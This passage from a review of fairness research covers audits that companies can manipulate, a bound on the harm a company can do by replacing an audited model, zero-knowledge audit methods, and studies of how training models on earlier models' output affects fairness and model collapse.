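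They tested the method on the Adult Income data with a model that gave women the favourable prediction 24% as often as men. The simulated company changed 32% of women's unfavourable answers on the audit interface, enough to pass a fairness test that requires women to get the favourable prediction at least 80% as often as men. With 127 of 750 queries reserved for comparisons, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time. The company must not influence the estimate of how often the name rule fails, because it could exaggerate that error rate and blame the guesses for its own false answers.

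Even an honest audit says little about the future if the company can replace its model the next day. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much damage a replacement could do. They assume that the new model must give the same answers as the old one on the records the auditor inspected, but may do anything elsewhere. The company can then raise the demographic parity gap by at least

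(N − B) / s,

where N is the number of records whose change would widen the gap, B is the number of records the auditor can inspect, and s is the size of the larger group. If B exceeds N, the bound is zero.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and approves 600 of the men and 500 of the women. It could widen the gap in approval rates by approving the 400 refused men and refusing the 500 approved women, so N = 900. If the auditor inspects 200 records, the bound is (900 − 200)/1,000 = 0.70, and the gap could rise from 0.10 to 0.80. This assumes that the auditor picks all 200 records from those 900. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 90 of them, and the gap could then rise by about 0.81. With more applicants, the gap could rise further because 200 inspections would protect a smaller share of them.

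The bound assumes that a company's model can fit any pattern of decisions. Real models are less flexible, and when Verma and colleagues tested logistic regressions and neural networks, the gap rose by less than the bound. A bank would also lose a lot of money by approving every man and refusing every woman. The result is best read as a limit on what a single audit can guarantee. The bound also assumes that the bank can change its model, and a commitment to the model, with proofs that the bank keeps using it, removes that assumption.

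### What the auditor has to trust

| Approach | What the auditor has to take on trust |
|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | The training data resembles real customers, and the bank uses the certified tree |
| FairProof | The chosen measure of similarity between people is sensible, and customers check their certificates |
| OATH | The recorded customers are real, and the records state their gender or race correctly |
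| Secret cases with known answers | The answers are right, the company hasn't seen them, and it keeps the same model afterwards |
| Two sources | The company doesn't recognise the auditor among its ordinary users, and the error rate of the matching is right |

OATH requires the least trust in the bank. If regulators could require any of these methods, it would probably be the best choice for checking a gap between groups. But it needs the bank's cooperation from the start, and current regulation doesn't provide for zero-knowledge proofs. The two-source audit gives weaker guarantees, but a regulator could start using it now on any service with a public interface. For private decisions such as loans, the auditor would have to collect the second source from customers, much as the 2022 paper does with its suing set.

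## Does training on earlier models' output make models less fair?

Even an honest bank that passes its audits can become less fair over the years if it trains each model on the previous model's output. In most of the experiments so far, this happened when earlier models supplied all or most of the training data. Including real data slowed the decline in fairness considerably.

### How rare cases disappear

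Papernot co-wrote the best-known paper on model collapse, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024). The paper is about generative models, which produce text or images rather than decisions. As rare cases disappeared, the models' output often became much less varied too.

The main cause is that each generation of models learns from a limited sample. If one record in 1,000 describes an unusual customer, a sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no such customer. The next model has no examples of that case to learn from, and neither do the models after it. Other possible causes are a model that is too simple for the data and a training procedure that distorts what the model learns.

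In the simplest version of the theory, each generation resamples the previous one's output. Every chain of generations eventually contains only one value, and the chance that a given value is the one left equals its original share. A group that starts as 10% of the data would disappear in 90% of chains and make up all the data in the other 10%. With 1,000 records per generation, this would take about 650 generations on average, so chance alone mostly endangers very small groups. If a large group disappears within a few generations, the models themselves are probably distorting the data.

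### How models change the data they learn from

Wyllie and colleagues use the term model-induced distribution shift (MIDS) for any change in the available data that earlier models caused and later models learn as truth. Model collapse is one form. Another is feedback through predictions, as when a bank uses last year's model to label this year's records. The third, disparity amplification, happens when people stop using a model that serves them badly. If women expect to be refused and stop applying, the next dataset will contain fewer of them.

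The researchers tested these effects on four image datasets. ColoredMNIST contains handwritten digits and ColoredSVHN contains photographed house numbers. For both, the task was to tell whether a digit was below 5. The researchers called one answer beneficial and coloured the digits red or green to create two groups. Green digits made up 70% of the images with the beneficial answer. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, labelled by gender and by whether the person is attractive. On FairFace, the task was to predict gender, and the researchers compared the results by race and age.

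In the classifier chains, the images always came from the same generative model, but each classifier trained on labels assigned by the previous one. Over 40 generations, accuracy on both digit datasets fell by 10–15%. The demographic parity gap and the equalized odds difference both grew, by about 0.2 each on ColoredSVHN. Accuracy on FairFace fell from 57% to chance within 10 generations.

The face results are weaker evidence about feedback than they seem. On FairFace, guessing would give about 50% accuracy, and a classifier trained on the original photographs reached 88%. On CelebA, accuracy was close to chance from the start. Most of the decline on both datasets came from the first set of generated images, before any classifier had learned from another.

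The digits are better evidence, but they make it easy for bias to grow. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite earlier findings that bias in classifiers grows mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than the right answer. The digits' groups are red and green, which are about as easy to recognise as groups can be, whereas gender may be much harder to recognise from a bank's records.

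### When the images deteriorate too

Each generative model in the generator chains learned from images made by its predecessor, and a new classifier learned from the results. The generated data stopped being useful for training classifiers at generation 15 on ColoredMNIST, at generation 5 on ColoredSVHN, and between generations 1 and 5 on the two face datasets. On CelebA, the share of the group the paper calls "minoritized" fell to 0%.

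That group was men, who make up about 42% of the original photographs, so this was not a small minority being missed in sampling. The researchers also chose which group to call "majoritized" after seeing which one the chain converged to. They measured the shares by running a classifier on 1,000 generated images, and the classifier may be unreliable once the faces have badly deteriorated. The result shows that a chain can lose a large group within a few generations, but it is weak evidence that chains tend to lose minorities in particular.

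Model collapse didn't always remove a group. On ColoredMNIST, the digits drifted towards something like an 8, while the split between red and green stayed roughly even. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which features of the original data will survive.

They also compared classifiers trained on the previous classifier's labels with classifiers trained on labels from a fixed model, which had been trained on the original data. On the digits, accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points lower with the fixed labeller, because it could no longer label the deteriorating images correctly. But its classifiers looked fairer, by 0.6 on ColoredMNIST, because they had ended up giving everybody the beneficial answer. Doing so satisfies both fairness measures perfectly but makes the classifiers useless.

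### Why every model looks fine

The most useful result for an auditor is that a chain of models can become much less fair while each model looks accurate and fair when tested against its predecessor's labels. On ColoredMNIST, classifiers agreed with those labels about 97% to 99% of the time. The equalized odds difference stayed below 0.06 on average when measured against those labels, but grew to more than 0.2 against the original labels. Wyllie and colleagues call this fairwashing through inadequate testing, although it can happen without anyone intending it.

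An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the original labels approve 50% of men and 50% of women. Each new model refuses 2% of the women whom its predecessor would have approved and 0.5% of the men, and changes nothing else. After 40 generations, the bank approves about 41% of men and 22% of women. With equal numbers of men and women, the last model's results are:

| Measure at generation 40 | Against the previous model's labels | Against the original labels |
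|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.7% | 82% |
| Equalized odds difference | 0.015 | 0.37 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The demographic parity gap is the same in both columns because it is calculated without reference labels. On ColoredMNIST, that gap was also large whichever labels the researchers used. A bank could therefore notice the drift by tracking its approval rates for men and women over the years, or by testing its models on an old dataset whose labels no model had influenced. Tracking approval rates can fail if the pool of applicants changes, for instance because women stop applying.

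The example assumes the mistakes always go in the same direction. If each model wrongly approved as many women as it wrongly refused, individual decisions would still get worse, but the gap wouldn't grow.

### Balancing the training data

Wyllie and colleagues tested a remedy called STAR (stratified algorithmic reparation). Algorithmic reparation is a proposal by Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) to use machine learning to redress past discrimination instead of just equalising error rates, or to abandon machine learning where it does harm. STAR simulates a small part of this by giving each combination of group and label as equal a share of every training batch as possible.

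For ColoredMNIST, a batch has 256 images, so each of the four combinations should get 64. The program draws 320 images and sorts them by combination. The two rarest combinations each make up 15% of the original data, so a typical draw contains about 48 images of each. The program fills the empty places at random, mostly with images from the common combinations. Each rare combination's share therefore rises from 15% to roughly a fifth of the batch, and the next generation starts from that share.

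In the classifier chains, this remedy clearly reduced unfairness on both digit datasets and on CelebA. It didn't help overall on FairFace, because the generative model produced too few faces from most racial groups to fill the quotas. The remedy also depends on knowing people's groups, so it could do little when the model that identified race was right about 80% of the time for white faces and about 45% for the others.

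In the generator chains, balancing the classifiers' data had inconsistent effects and sometimes made things worse. Balancing the generators' data usually worked better, but on ColoredSVHN it made the images more balanced and the classifiers less fair. This may be because the program reuses images of rare groups more often, so they go through more rounds of copying and deteriorate faster.

The fairness measures also gave conflicting results for STAR. On ColoredMNIST, the demographic parity gap kept shrinking, but the equalized odds difference began to rise after generation 15. This is expected because the original labels favour green, so a model that treats the colours more equally must make some predictions that differ from them.

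### Real data and the limits of the experiments

Adding real data worked better than any rebalancing. When half of the training data for the ColoredMNIST classifiers was real, accuracy stayed at about 92% to 93% for 40 generations, and the equalized odds difference stayed at about 0.03 or less. More real data also slowed the decline in the generator chains. But real data can become less representative when badly served people leave. When the researchers simulated this by letting each classifier's decisions determine which real records the next generation received, the mixture of real and synthetic data still did far better than synthetic data alone.

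The main experiments are close to a worst case. All of the synthetic data came from the immediately preceding model, whereas a dataset collected from the web would mix output from many models, including early ones with fewer accumulated errors. The starting images and labels also came from models, so some errors were present before the chain began. The experiments also had no real use case. Wyllie and colleagues say they cannot claim to have achieved equity or justice, and that they used equal quotas partly because they are not experts in reparation.

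They clarify that although they often describe models as causing these shifts, they place the responsibility mainly on the people who own and use the models and who collect and publish the data. They also warn that others might use the work to "fuel despair" about long-term existential harms, and ask readers to consider the current harms of models.

### Is the decline inevitable?

For classifiers, Taori and Hashimoto proved in 2023 that bias can grow only up to a certain limit. According to Wyllie and colleagues, the limit depends on how much of the data was labeled by models and on whether the model preserves the label bias of the original data. Suppose 40% of women with a certain income repaid their loans, and the bank knows nothing else about them. A model that approves a random 40% of them keeps that proportion the same in the next model's training data. A model that always predicts the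 more likely outcome rejects them all, and the next model learns to do the same.

For generative models, the dispute is mostly about what happens to the old data. Shumailov and colleagues proved that collapse is inevitable when each generation learns only from the previous generation's output. But in their test with a small language model, keeping 10% of the original data led to only minor degradation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that collapse can be avoided altogether if developers keep the real data and add each generation's output to it.

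Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same result more consistent with collapse being avoided, because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that several of the most prominent disaster scenarios rest on unrealistic assumptions, above all that developers throw away all their old data. Schaeffer also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so *Position* is not an independent assessment of the dispute.

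By 2026, researchers agreed more about the extremes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable without real data and says that accumulating real data can mitigate it. How much real data is enough remains unclear. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference, while *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. Both can be true, because the first result is about errors building up over generations and the second is about whether a model keeps improving as it gets more data.

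None of this settles the question of fairness, because average performance can stay stable while performance for a small group declines seriously. If a group makes up 2% of customers and its error rate rises from 10% to 40%, the overall error rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points. Schaeffer and colleagues think the general threat is overstated, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously and note that it can harm marginalized groups most.

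Filtering the synthetic data, a common remedy, can make this worse. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that keep only the synthetic records resembling their own real ones. A bank with few customers from some minority will tend to filter out synthetic records of that minority as unrealistic. The researchers proved that such filtering speeds up collapse. Combining reference information from several organisations, without sharing the raw records, reduced the loss of diversity.

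### A test with a language model

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether gender bias grows when a language model trains on its own text. They used a small model with half a billion parameters and 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. After training, the model had to choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, they compared how often the model was right about men and about women. They combined the differences into an "equal opportunity gap" that gives large differences extra weight and is measured in percentage points.

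They generated new biographies in two ways. In the seeded version, the model received the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a real biography and wrote the rest. In the few-shot version, it received three real examples and wrote a new biography. They then either continued training from the latest model or restarted each time from the same earlier one. They also trained a control model repeatedly on the real biographies. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

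| Training over five rounds | Highest gap | Final gap | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point for all | – | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| Seeded, continued | 20.37 | 19.38 | 32.08 |
| Few-shot, continued | 18.82 | 13.45 | 24.63 |
| Seeded, restarted | 18.34 | 17.92 | 39.14 |
| Few-shot, restarted | 19.66 | 18.90 | 37.31 |
| Human biographies only | 13.18 | 12.57 | 34.57 |

The restarted models are the best evidence that synthetic data increased the bias. Their gaps grew by about 5 or 6 points while their general knowledge declined only moderately, and the control's gap didn't grow at all. The second row is less clear. Most of its fall in MMLU probably came from training repeatedly on the same narrow kind of text, since the control also lost more than 7 points.

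The few-shot model that ended near its starting gap comes closest to showing no amplification, but the result isn't very reassuring. By then, its MMLU score was no better than guessing, and its accuracy on professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. The gap may have shrunk because the model had become worse at recognising everyone.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness declines before ordinary measures show any serious damage. The first round of the seeded, continued version supports this, since the gap rose to 15.84 while MMLU hardly moved. But the gap then stayed at about that level until it jumped to 20.37 in the fourth round, and by then MMLU had already fallen by more than 8 points. They also point out that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, kept improving. They measured it on each round's own training data, however, so the improvement mainly shows that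 the model could easily predict its own output.

The overall gap also depends heavily on a few professions. In the seeded, continued version, the model recognised female nurses about 9 points more often than male ones at the start and 43 points more often at the end. For attorneys, the difference in favour of men grew from 21 to 49 points. For interior designers, the difference in favour of women started at 30 points, reached 49 in the second-to-last round and ended at 21. With swings this large and no reported spread between repeated runs, small differences between the versions mean little.

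Human text also did not protect the seeded models the way real data protected the digit classifiers. With 30-token seeds, humans had written nearly half of each biography on average, but the gap still grew. This may be because the opening often reveals a person's gender, while the model fills in the career. If so, the share of real data matters less than whether that data includes the part the model gets wrong.
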